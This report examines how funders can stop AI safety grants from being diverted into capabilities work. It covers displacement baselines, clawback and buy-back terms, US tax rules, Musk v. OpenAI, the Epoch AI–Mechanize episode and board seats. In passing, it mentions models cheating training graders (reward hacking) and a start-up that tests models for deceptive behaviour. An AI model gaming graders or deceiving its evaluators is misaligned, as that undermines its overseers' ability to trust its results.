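Suppose the donor withholds one dollar of the grant for every dollar that the lab's own safety spending falls below the baseline. A lab that wants only $20 million of safety work in total can spend $15 million of its own, collect $5 million from the donor and move the $5 million it saved to capabilities. The penalty therefore only halves the displacement. The donor can prevent the rest by paying nothing unless the lab spends the full $20 million of its own money, but must then be prepared to withhold the whole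 grant over a small shortfall, or to reclaim it if the money has already gone out.

The harder problem is choosing the baseline. It should equal what the lab would have spent on safety without the grant, which nobody can observe once the grant exists. AI companies grow so fast that almost any past figure, including the obvious substitute of last year's spending, will be too low. If a lab spent $12 million last year and was about to raise this to $20 million, a $12 million baseline would let it replace $8 million of its own planned spending with grant money and still comply. A fixed percentage of the lab's total spending would keep up with growth, but a single large purchase of computing power would then raise the amount the lab must spend on safety, and few labs would sign such a clause.

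The lab's own plan for the coming year is a better guide, but managers who expect a grant can leave the project out of the budget before negotiations begin. Batniji and Bendavid note that governments, too, may reallocate money in anticipation of aid.

Even past spending is hard to count, because safety teams share chips and engineers with product teams. A lab can also meet its baseline by applying the safety label to work it already does, such as training a chatbot to refuse embarrassing requests. The donor could instead use a baseline from before the lab knew of the grant that counts things that are harder to relabel, such as the number of people on a named team and the computing time reserved for them. The lab could still move good researchers off the team and replace them with beginners, but its employees could see this.

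The published terms deal with only part of the problem. DSIT forbids recipients to obtain undeclared funding for work that the grant has paid for in full, and may report them to the police if they do so dishonestly. It does not pay for activities that other sources fully fund. It also requires that the grant does not subsidise the recipient's other economic or research activities, a condition that comes from the law on state subsidies. A lab that quietly cut its safety budget might be going against the purpose of that condition, but none of these terms sets a minimum for the lab's own safety spending.

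Before awarding a grant, some funders ask what would happen without it. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which offered universities and nonprofits up to £200,000 per project, sought research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to its *Grants* page. An applicant can easily claim this, but a funder can ask for evidence, such as a record that managers considered the project and turned it down. Batniji and Bendavid suggest that aid is less likely to displace a government's own money if it extends a programme than if it pays for activities the government already supports. For a lab, the equivalent would be a grant that pays for five new researchers rather than five it already employs.

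### Projects inside companies

Under its AI governance call, Open Philanthropy gave general support only to nonprofits, so a company could apply only for a restricted grant. It said it was open to funding projects inside for-profit companies this way but expected such grants to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons". It did not list the reasons, though it told applicants that organisations without charitable status under US law would need additional checks. Open Philanthropy kept the call open under its new name, Coefficient Giving, until January 2026. Arizona State University wrote that Coefficient Giving's June 2026 call on global health and wellbeing also admitted for-profit applicants if they were "appropriately structured".

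Other funders accept companies on special terms. UK AISI's alignment programme was open to them, subject to additional conditions from the funders in the coalition. DSIT's contract limits the funded work to non-commercial research. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* says companies can apply but should be prepared to explain why they need a grant. This requirement is a simple test for displacement, because a company that could easily pay for the project itself will struggle to explain why it needs one.

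A start-up with eight employees that builds tests for dangerous behaviour may have no money of its own to divert, and the Czech results suggest that a grant could even lead it to spend more. The grant may still help to build a company that later turns to capabilities work, but that risk is separate from displacement.

Even a careful agreement with a frontier lab is difficult to check, because the lab's safety budget could rise or fall by more than the amount of a $10 million grant for unrelated reasons, such as a delayed chip delivery or a few senior researchers leaving. A donor that still wants to fund work inside the lab has the best chance of adding to its safety work by choosing a project that the lab has already refused to fund and that needs access to its unreleased models. If outsiders could do the same work, the donor can pay them instead.

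## Recovering money and enforcing the terms

When a recipient breaks the terms of a safety grant, the funder can stop paying, ask for its money back or go to court. Its options depend mostly on what it wrote into the grant agreement. The best-known remedy is a clawback, a term that requires the recipient to return money if it breaks a stated condition.

### Remedies in a grant agreement

The easiest remedy is to withhold the next instalment, because the funder still has the money and does not need to go to court. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms & Conditions* allow it to suspend payments if the recipient breaks the agreement, changes its leadership significantly, or comes under someone else's control. A safety funder could use similar terms to stop paying an organisation that is moving away from safety work, without having to prove that anyone misspent any money.

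Withholding payment cannot recover money the funder has already paid, and it is no longer possible after the last instalment. A funder that pays a two-year, $2 million grant in eight equal quarterly instalments risks $250,000 at a time, rather than the full $2 million it would risk by paying everything at the start.

A repayment clause covers money that the recipient already has. The Gates Foundation can demand back any part of a grant that the recipient used in material breach of the agreement, "as determined by the Foundation in its discretion". The foundation therefore decides whether a breach has occurred, but a recipient that disagrees can refuse to pay and force it to sue. Because the clause covers only the misused part, a grantee that spent $150,000 of a $2 million grant on a forbidden training run would owe $150,000. If the foundation also ended the grant, the grantee would owe any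 unspent money as well.

The agreement can instead pass the money to another charity if the recipient breaches it, an arrangement lawyers call a gift over. A donor might fund a safety institute on the condition that a named university receives the remaining money if the institute starts building commercial models. The university then has its own reason to watch the institute and sue, even after the donor has died or lost interest. A gift over can also suit individual American donors, who may lose their tax deduction if they keep a right to take a gift back. The Gates Foundation's terms include a milder version. When a grant ends, the foundation can have unspent money returned, move it to another project it funds, or agree with the recipient on another charitable purpose.

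A gift over works best for an endowment or a building, which still exists when the breach is discovered. Most of a research grant is spent on salaries, so little may be left to pass on.

### Making a company buy back the funder's shares

An investor can have a stronger remedy, because its shares may still be valuable after the company has spent the money. In December 2016, the Gates Foundation (2016) agreed to buy $20 million of shares in Vir Biotechnology, a start-up with a new vaccine technology. This was a program-related investment, meaning one made mainly for a charitable purpose. Vir promised to use the money only to develop its technology for diseases that matter in poor countries, to spend at least half of it on HIV and tuberculosis, and to make the resulting products affordable there.

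The agreement sets out what happens if Vir breaks these promises:

1. A "Charitability Default" occurs if Vir materially breaches the spending restrictions, the promises on access or certain legal duties, such as reporting. Whichever side learns of it must tell the other, and Vir must propose a remedy.
2. Vir has a fixed period to put things right. If it denies the default, the period starts only when the dispute process has found against it.
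3. If Vir still fails, the foundation can require it to buy back all the foundation's shares or find another buyer.
4. The price is the original price plus 5% compound interest a year or, if the foundation prefers, the current market value set by an independent appraiser.

After five years, the interest formula gives about $25.5 million, and Vir would owe that much even if the shares had halved in value. If the appraiser valued them at $60 million, Vir would owe $60 million.

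Vir might also buy the shares back shortly before a lucrative deal. The agreement therefore entitles the foundation to the difference in price if, within six months, Vir signs a deal to sell itself or files for a public offering at more than twice the buy-back valuation. The deal must also close within a year. If the foundation had received $30 million for shares that would have brought $90 million in the sale, Vir would owe it another $60 million.

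Vir has to buy back the shares only as far as the law on payments to shareholders permits. Such laws generally forbid a buy-back that would leave a company unable to pay its creditors, so the right to a buy-back is weakest when the company is in financial trouble.

A safety funder could copy most of these terms and define default as spending the investment on capabilities work. The market-value option would be especially useful, because an AI start-up that breaks its promise may become very valuable by doing so. But the foundation must sell all of its shares or none, so a safety funder that sold under the same terms would lose any influence its shares gave it just when it had most reason to worry about the company.

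The Vir agreement also gives the foundation a licence to use the funded technology after a default. Such a licence helps a funder that wants a vaccine to reach more people, but not one that wants to slow a technology's spread.

These rights do not guarantee the result a funder wants. According to ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail*, the Gates Foundation has both a right and an obligation to claw back investments that no longer serve their charitable purpose. The foundation had invested in the vaccine developers CureVac and BioNTech and made grants to Moderna, all with access terms, but ImpactAlpha concluded that the agreements "appear to have failed their biggest real-world test", which was supplying COVID-19 vaccines to poor countries.

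### When US law obliges a foundation to seek its money

American private foundations must include a repayment clause in some of their grants. Tax law requires them to exercise "expenditure responsibility" over these grants and taxes them if they do not. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, a guide from the US tax authority, the duty generally applies to grants to:

- other private foundations
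- tax-exempt organisations that are not charities, such as social welfare groups
- organisations with no tax exemption, which include ordinary companies.

The duty does not apply to grants to public charities, which typically have broad public support, so many nonprofit safety groups fall outside it. A foundation can treat a foreign organisation as a public charity if a qualified tax adviser confirms in writing that it is likely to qualify. According to *Expenditure Responsibility*, a guide by the law firm Adler & Colvin, the duty has also applied since 2006 to some grants from donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants). The rules do not bind individuals who give their own money directly.

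Before making a grant, the foundation must look into the recipient's managers, history and practices. The U.S. Treasury's *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations* (1972) gives the example of a new group that wants to open drug clinics and has an official with a criminal conviction. The foundation checks the records and speaks to his probation officer, and it may make the grant because it considers the managers well qualified. If a recipient has used earlier grants properly, the foundation ordinarily needs no new inquiry. A foundation could meet this standard without asking whether an AI lab plans to sell its research.

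An officer of the recipient must then sign a written commitment to:

- repay any part of the grant that it does not use for the grant's purposes
- report every year on its spending and progress
- keep records and let the foundation see its books
- keep the money out of lobbying, elections, non-charitable activities and grants to others that break the same rules.

The foundation can rely on the yearly reports unless it has reason to doubt them. It must itself report to the IRS on each grant, including any diversion it knows about. If the recipient is another foundation, or a company receiving a program-related investment, the Treasury rules require it to keep the money in a separate account only if the funder asks. A safety funder should ask, because the money is much harder to trace once the recipient has mixed it with other funds.

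The first time a recipient diverts money, the foundation must take all reasonable steps to recover it or have the recipient restore it to the project. The IRS's *Violations of expenditure responsibility requirements* explains that the foundation must also withhold further payments until the recipient promises not to do it again and takes "extraordinary precautions". After a second diversion, the foundation must withhold payments until it has the money back or the recipient has restored it. If neither happens, the foundation must try to recover the whole grant. The U.S. Treasury counts a lawsuit as a reasonable step where appropriate, but not if the foundation probably couldn't collect on a judgment.

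Suppose a recipient diverts grant money for the first time, in the amount of $400,000. The foundation learns of this but pays another $1 million without trying to recover the money or asking for assurances. The taxable amount is $1.4 million. If the foundation tries to recover the $400,000 but makes the next payment too early, the taxable amount is $1 million. If it follows all the rules, it owes no tax, even if it never gets the money back.

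The tax penalises the funder for failing to try, and sometimes for poor paperwork. The IRS cites a Tax Court case in which a foundation's grants were taxable partly because its documents lacked the required commitments. In another case, a grant was taxable because the foundation left it off its annual return, even though the foundation later corrected the mistake.

The rules do little to keep a grant out of capabilities work if the grant's purpose is vague. A recipient can depart from its original budget as long as the new use fits the stated purpose, which may be as broad as general support for the recipient's charitable work. If the purpose is "research on AI alignment", a lab could spend the whole grant on improving training from human feedback, and none of that spending would count as diversion.

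### Who can go to court

To sue, a funder needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. A foundation with a signed repayment clause can sue on the contract. A donor who has made an unconditional gift to a charity usually cannot sue over how the charity uses it, because the money no longer belongs to the donor and the law treats the public as the beneficiary. The state attorney general acts for the public and can sue a charity for misusing its assets.

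An attorney general may have other priorities, or may accept a settlement that the donor considers too weak. This happened in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, which a New York appeals court decided in 2001. R. Brinkley Smithers had promised the hospital $10 million in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment centre. After he died, the hospital decided to sell the centre's building, and his widow objected. The attorney general settled with the hospital, but the court allowed the widow to sue on behalf of the estate. Courts in other states do not have to follow this decision, so a donor cannot count on the same result.

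The Robertson family's dispute with Princeton shows how much a lawsuit can cost. In 1961, Marie Robertson gave $35 million to support the university's school of public affairs, through a foundation whose board included family and university representatives. Her family argued that Princeton had strayed from the gift's main purpose of preparing graduates for government careers. According to Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008), the family sued after Marie's son William opposed a plan to have the university's investment company manage the money, and the family's three representatives on the foundation's board were among the plaintiffs.

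The case began in 2002 and settled in December 2008. Princeton agreed to pay family charities $50 million plus $40 million for legal fees, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Princeton Legal Battle Raises Questions* (2008). Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson lawsuit settled* put the university's own legal costs at more than $40 million. The foundation's assets, then worth at least $700 million, moved to a restricted fund that Princeton alone controls.

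The two sides' combined legal costs were more than twice the original gift, before adjusting for inflation. The family recovered about 7% of the fund for other charitable work and lost its role in managing the rest. The family had a written purpose for the gift, seats on the board and enough money for six years of litigation, and few AI safety donors have all three.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the main test so far of whether a donor can hold an AI lab to its original purpose. Musk co-founded the lab in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes messages his lawyers cited as evidence that the money came with conditions. When Sam Altman, another co-founder, asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that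 went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit devoted to developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

By 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise money, but not on who should control it. Musk left the board in February 2018, and the others created the company in 2019. Microsoft invested $13 billion in it over the next four years. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024.

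Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property that the recipient must use for a particular charitable purpose, and it can exist without an ordinary contract. Musk argued that his gifts had created such a trust, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, breached it by moving the nonprofit's staff and technology into a company that made investors and insiders rich. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them breach the trust.

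OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's gifts carried no conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). They also argued that he had supported creating a for-profit company and was suing to hurt a competitor. OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a nonprofit forever (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

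The jury did not decide between these accounts, because OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that OpenAI counted from events in 2017, when his direct donations stopped, and 2019, when the company was created. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion in a deal that he said removed the cap on investors' profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss the case before trial because the date when the three years began depended on disputed facts.

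The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that the claims were filed too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reproduced the verdict form, which shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Musk's messages created a trust or whether OpenAI broke it.

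Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings.

Musk asked the court to make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's own nonprofit, to remove Altman and Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company. Winning would not have returned his gifts to him, but these remedies could have changed how OpenAI is run far more than a refund would have. However, they depended on the judge being willing to break up one of the world's most valuable companies.

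The trial also had little to do with whether OpenAI's work was dangerous. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety and told them the case concerned an alleged breach of trust. A donor who wants a court to consider capabilities work has to address it in the agreement.

### Writing terms that a court can apply

Musk's lawyers had to piece together a restriction from old messages, which OpenAI could argue were too vague to create one. A signed one-page agreement could have removed most of that argument, for example by requiring OpenAI to repay the gifts if it moved its research staff or technology into a company that could pay profits to investors.

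The grant agreement should also define a breach as an event that is easy to date, such as creating a subsidiary or starting a training run above an agreed size. "Abandoning the safety mission" is much harder to date because it can take years and people will disagree about when it happened. On OpenAI's account, the time limit for suing had expired by 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, so many donors would have seen how commercial the lab had become only when it was too late to sue.

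The agreement should name who can enforce it, and who takes over if the funder closes or the donor dies. The successor could be another foundation, or a charity that would receive the money under a gift over. Naming one spares the donor's family from proving its standing, as Smithers's widow had to.

The funder should record the date of any possible breach and the last day it could sue. Time limits depend on the state and the kind of claim. California generally allows four years for breach of a written contract, but even that would have been too short for a claim that arose in 2019. If the two sides want to negotiate first, they can sign an agreement that pauses the time limit while they talk.

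The Gates Foundation's agreement with Vir helps the foundation notice a breach early. An officer or director of Vir must certify every year that the company has met the terms and describe how it used the money. The foundation can inspect the books once a year, or more often if it reasonably suspects a default. Similar certificates from an AI lab would help the funder decide when to investigate, and a false one would be good evidence that the lab had hidden the problem.

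### Why a clawback weakens with time

Suppose a safety nonprofit receives $2 million at the start of a two-year project and spends it evenly. If the funder discovers a breach after 18 months, only $500,000 is left. If the nonprofit has no other assets, the funder can recover at most that amount, and collecting it would probably close the organisation and end its useful work too. A funder that cares about safety may therefore prefer not to reclaim the money, and a recipient that expects this has less reason to fear the repayment clause.

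A frontier lab that spends a safety grant on capabilities work can repay it in full and continue that work. A $10 million refund is less than one-thousandth of what Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. If the repayment clause doesn't charge interest, the lab has in effect received a free loan. Interest at 5% a year would raise the repayment to about $12.2 million after four years, still a small cost for a company of that size. The funder could instead demand several times the grant, but American and British courts may refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty.

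Repayment also leaves the recipient with whatever it built. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, and his damages expert attributed $134 billion of its value to those donations, more than 3,500 times as much. OpenAI disputed that it owed anything. Even if the expert's figure was a hundred times too high, a clause requiring OpenAI to return the $38 million would have left it with nearly all the benefit of his early support. A funder of a new lab should therefore prefer small instalments, or shares with a buy-back right at market value, to a promise of repayment.

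Clawbacks are probably most useful against organisations between these extremes, such as a start-up with enough money to repay a grant but not enough to ignore the cost. They don't help with displacement, because it doesn't break the terms of the grant.

No funder is widely known to have reclaimed a safety grant because the recipient used it for capabilities work. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest, but it was about OpenAI's change of structure and sought money for its nonprofit. Some funders may have recovered money privately, since neither side benefits from publicity. Others may have declined to renew a grant, which is cheaper than suing.

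### When the funder goes bankrupt

AI safety groups have had to return grants for a different reason, the donor's bankruptcy. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried financed a large programme of grants for AI safety and other causes, went bankrupt in November 2022. The managers of a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments the company made before the collapse if it intended to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received too little in return. Grants are particularly vulnerable to these claims because a donor gets nothing of equal value back. US bankruptcy law covers payments from the two years before the bankruptcy, and state laws often go back further.

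A recipient may have to return money even if it broke no promise. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that hosted several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and related entities in 2022. In October 2023, FTX's lawyers asked the bankruptcy court to let them seek information from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, about $6.5 million it had received from FTX.

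A clawback returns money to a funder when the recipient has broken the grant's terms. If the funder goes bankrupt, however, its bankruptcy estate can recover money even from a recipient that complied, and use it to repay the funder's creditors. The funder and recipient cannot rule this out in the grant agreement. A repayment clause may add to the recipient's risk, because the funder's contractual rights normally pass to the estate. The estate's managers could then use a clause written to protect safety to collect money for creditors.

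## Staff, findings and new companies that grant terms do not reach

A grant agreement binds the organisation that signs it, but not an employee who resigns a year later, a company that reads the organisation's papers, or a start-up that former staff create with investors' money. If the grantee spent every dollar as agreed, the funder has nothing to claw back, even if the skills and results it paid for now help to make AI more powerful.

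### Epoch AI and Mechanize

The best-known example involves Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group founded in 2022. At its launch, Epoch said it would study trends in machine learning and forecast when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Its seven founders included Jaime Sevilla, its director, and Tamay Besiroglu. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, Open Philanthropy gave it about $13.3 million between June 2022 and March 2025, nearly all as general support, and another $8.5 million in April 2025.

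That same month, Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Barnett had already left Epoch. Fortune reported that Besiroglu and Erdil would stay at the nonprofit "for another month or so".

Mechanize started with software engineering. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) describes its product, a training environment made up of a written task, a working codebase and a grader that checks whether the model completed the task. An AI developer has its model attempt the task many times and uses reinforcement learning to make the successful behaviour more common. One engineer takes about a week to build a task, and spends most of that time making the grader fair and hard to cheat. Building a good benchmark takes much the same skill, and Epoch's staff had been building benchmarks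 with the help of philanthropic money.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Other critics objected that money meant for AI safety had trained people who would now speed AI up. The founders did not share the critics' view of the danger. They wanted full automation as soon as possible because they expected it to bring enormous economic growth and higher living standards. The blogger thezvi, though hostile, accepted in *You Better Mechanize* that starting the company made sense given the founders' beliefs, which he thought were wrong.

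Sevilla stayed at Epoch. He wrote that he had started it to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said his colleagues held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him could still use Epoch's work. Epoch describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good. It acknowledges that many of its projects may advance AI, and says it chooses them to improve public understanding.

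A general-support grant to an organisation with that mission permits much work that a safety donor might dislike. Donors did get the data and forecasts they had paid for. Those who gave in 2022 have a stronger complaint if they relied on the founders' concern about AI risk, because the organisation could still be spending their money after its leaders changed their minds. Shorter grants would reduce that problem but make it harder to hire people for long projects.

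Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has continued to support Epoch, giving it $26.1 million in 2026, including $22.7 million in general support in October. It may have judged that Epoch's research was worth the risk of losing more staff to industry, or that Mechanize would have little effect on AI progress.

That second judgement became harder to defend in August 2026, when Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology. Sina reported in September that Google had completed the deal (*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026). Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had joined Google DeepMind, mostly to work on mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final adjustments.

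### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI had already faced criticism over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them.

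Under the contract, Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced a new model, o3, in December. OpenAI promoted o3 partly on its FrontierMath score of 25.2%, when the previous best was 2.0%. Epoch then named OpenAI as its sponsor, but did not at first say who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

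Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was funding their work, but many did not know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relayed a claim that more than 60 contributors were unaware of OpenAI's involvement. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that OpenAI's critics had seized on the affair by January 2025. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch had made mistakes and said OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

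As a customer, OpenAI got ownership of the problems, a veto over sharing them and control over when its role became public. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch far more money by then, but general support does not normally come with such rights. In March 2025, after OpenAI's ownership had become public, Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. The grant may have been a good one, but it improved a test whose main set of problems belongs to a frontier lab.

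A funder could easily have dealt with the secrecy by requiring the grantee, in the grant agreement, to report any paid work for a frontier lab within 30 days and to refuse contracts that would prevent it from doing so. Most nonprofits could accept these terms, though they might lose some company contracts. Epoch has since promised to disclose industry sponsorship and data access from the start.

### Where trainees go to work

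Training programmes produce little except trained graduates, so a funder cannot judge them without knowing where those graduates go. MATS, a nonprofit fellowship in AI safety, gave each fellow in its summer 2026 programme 12 weeks of mentoring, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. In its call for applicants, MATS said that it had supported 446 fellows, that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. According to another MATS notice, these percentages cover only people who graduated before 2025.

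Few alumni report working on capabilities. In a 2024 survey, MATS found three, two of whom described working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. But only 72 people, or 46% of those asked, had answered in time for the main statistics, and alumni who have moved to capabilities work may be less willing to answer a safety programme's survey. The 123 respondents to a 2025 MATS survey were also heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, according to an analysis of the results. The true share is probably higher than the surveys suggest, though it would have to be many times higher before most of the training money was supporting capabilities work.

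The start-ups are harder to classify because they may later turn to other work. They include Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Theorem, which has worked with Anthropic on mathematical proofs that software is secure. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders, so its donors now pay to train people to start organisations. Those donors should ask what the organisations are doing several years later.

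Many funders would count a graduate who joins the safety team at a frontier lab as a success. Some safety work can only be done inside the lab, such as testing a model before release or changing how the company trains it, and a safety team can't do this work if everyone worried about AI refuses to join. Outside researchers also benefit when someone inside understands their findings. MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it would be inconsistent for it to treat a job at those companies as a failure.

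The benefit of a graduate joining a lab depends on what they do there. A lab can reassign a safety researcher to a product team, and good safety staff may make the company more attractive to customers and other recruits. A funder should therefore ask alumni what their role is and how it has changed, not just where they work. It could also compare alumni with applicants it narrowly rejected. If those applicants join the same labs just as often, the programme has probably not increased the labs' supply of staff, although it may have made some graduates better at safety work.

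### Reviewing and owning the results

A funder can ask for the right to see results before publication and to delay or block those that would mainly help capabilities. A small safety nonprofit that depends on the funder would probably accept a delay of a month or two. Universities often accept a short delay for comments but resist a veto, partly because American export rules exempt research that its authors are free to publish. If a sponsor can block publication, the university may need government licences before some foreign students can join the project. Epoch asks for full editorial independence from the organisations it works with, so it would presumably refuse a veto too.

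A veto on publication also deprives the funder of the outside criticism that makes research reliable, and it can deny young researchers the publications they need to get their next job. A veto makes most sense for new training methods, which other developers could copy from a paper, and least for forecasts and statistics intended for the public. Inside a frontier lab, a veto would achieve almost nothing, because the lab could use a method without publishing it.

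A funder that owns the code and data has more lasting control, because it can license them for safety research and refuse everyone else. This can work for a benchmark, as OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath shows. But copyright does not cover the ideas in a paper, and patenting a method requires publishing it. Universities usually want to own what their staff invent, and researchers who now release their code openly would lose many of the users who find its faults.

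Some critics asked whether Mechanize had used Epoch's benchmarks, but they have not shown that it did. A funder that owned the benchmarks could have demanded payment for such use or stopped it, but it could not have owned Besiroglu's understanding of how to write a good test. He and Erdil also stayed at Epoch for a month after announcing their company. A funder can guard against such overlap by requiring the grantee to forbid staff to build a related business while it pays them. Few good candidates would object if they could still do unrelated work in their spare time.

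### Stopping payment when people leave

Under a key-person clause, the funder can suspend payment if a named person leaves. American federal agencies use a mild version, in which a grantee generally needs approval if the lead researcher will be away from the project for more than three months or cuts their time on it by a quarter. A university can accept this easily for a project built around one professor.

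If Open Philanthropy had paid its $8.5 million grant to Epoch in eight equal instalments, and Besiroglu had left after the first, the funder could have held back about $7.4 million. Withholding that money would have hurt the colleagues who stayed at Epoch without stopping Mechanize, which had its own investors. Coefficient Giving's later grants suggest that it wanted those colleagues to continue.

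Key-person clauses also make recruitment harder, since a junior researcher may lose their job if someone more senior resigns. And they let the named person pressure the grantee by threatening to leave. A fairer version would pause new payments for 60 days while the organisation proposes a replacement, but continue to cover existing salaries. This would give the funder time to find out whether only one person had left or the organisation had changed direction.

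### Binding a successor company

A successor clause passes the grantee's promises to any organisation that takes over its work. It usually applies to a merger, a sale of most of the assets or a change of legal form, and can extend to subsidiaries. A nonprofit with no plans to become a company loses little by agreeing to the clause, but one that hopes to raise investment may refuse, because investors will pay less for a company that has inherited restrictions.

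Ordinary grant wording would not have covered either step between Epoch and Google. Mechanize was a new company with its own investors, and Epoch continued to exist. Google then hired people from Mechanize and took a non-exclusive licence, which left the company in business under a new chief executive. The Next Web reports that Google had used the same approach in 2025 with Windsurf, a coding start-up, in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Such deals are attractive partly because they avoid much of the antitrust scrutiny of a takeover.

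A funder that also invests in a start-up could define the trigger more broadly, for example as any deal in which one buyer hires a third of the technical staff within six months and licenses the main technology. The start-up would then have to refuse the licence or pay the funder an agreed share of the proceeds. Google would still owe the funder nothing, since it never signed the agreement, and the staff could resign and join Google without a licence. Founders would resist the clause because such a deal may be their best chance of a large payout.

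### Non-compete agreements

Only a promise by employees themselves would bind them after they leave. A non-compete agreement bars someone from joining or starting a competing business for a set period. California, home to much of the AI industry, voids these agreements for employees, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, the rule has applied wherever the employee signed, and an employer that tries to enforce such an agreement can be sued. A funder cannot avoid the rule by having the grantee collect the signatures.

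Courts elsewhere enforce some non-competes, usually to protect trade secrets or customer relationships. A nonprofit that publishes its research has few of either, and courts may not accept its wish to slow AI progress as an interest worth protecting. Even a valid non-compete would make recruitment harder, because a young researcher with several job options has little reason to pick the employer that limits their next job. A ban on working for frontier labs would also keep people out of the labs' safety teams.

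California treats promises between organisations more leniently. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that judges should ask whether a restriction on a business is reasonable, instead of striking it down automatically. A funder can therefore ask the nonprofit itself not to invest in a capabilities company, license its data to one or lend it staff. Such a promise could have kept Epoch from helping Mechanize, but Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett would still have been free to start the company.

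## Taking a seat on the board

Some funders ask for a seat on the recipient's board, particularly if they care more about the organisation's direction than about one project. A grant agreement covers only the situations its drafters foresaw, whereas a director takes part in decisions as they come up, including unexpected ones, such as whether to create a for-profit company or accept an investor's terms.

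### What a director can do

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain how nonprofit boards normally work. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said that directors oversee the officers but do not run the organisation. One of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and they may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

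Directors can also see budgets, contracts and plans that donors can't, but they depend on managers to provide them. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial, this did not surprise her because she was used to the board not being well informed. A funder negotiating for a seat could ask the organisation to promise the board a report before certain events, such as the release of a new model.

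One director can rarely decide a vote. On a board of nine, this happens only if the other eight split evenly. Otherwise, the director can only try to persuade them. Some investors also negotiate the right to veto certain decisions, such as selling the company's main technology. A safety funder could ask for the same, but most organisations would hesitate to give one donor that power.

### Seats, observers and shares

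How a funder obtains its place on the board affects how easily it can lose it.

| Arrangement | Vote | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Seat by invitation | Yes | The other directors can usually decline to renew it |
| Seat promised by contract | Yes | It lasts as long as the contract says, but the funder may have to sue if the organisation breaks its promise |
| Observer's place | No | The contract expires or either side withdraws |
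| Class of shares that elects a director | Yes | The class usually has to agree to give up the right, which often ends when the company goes public |

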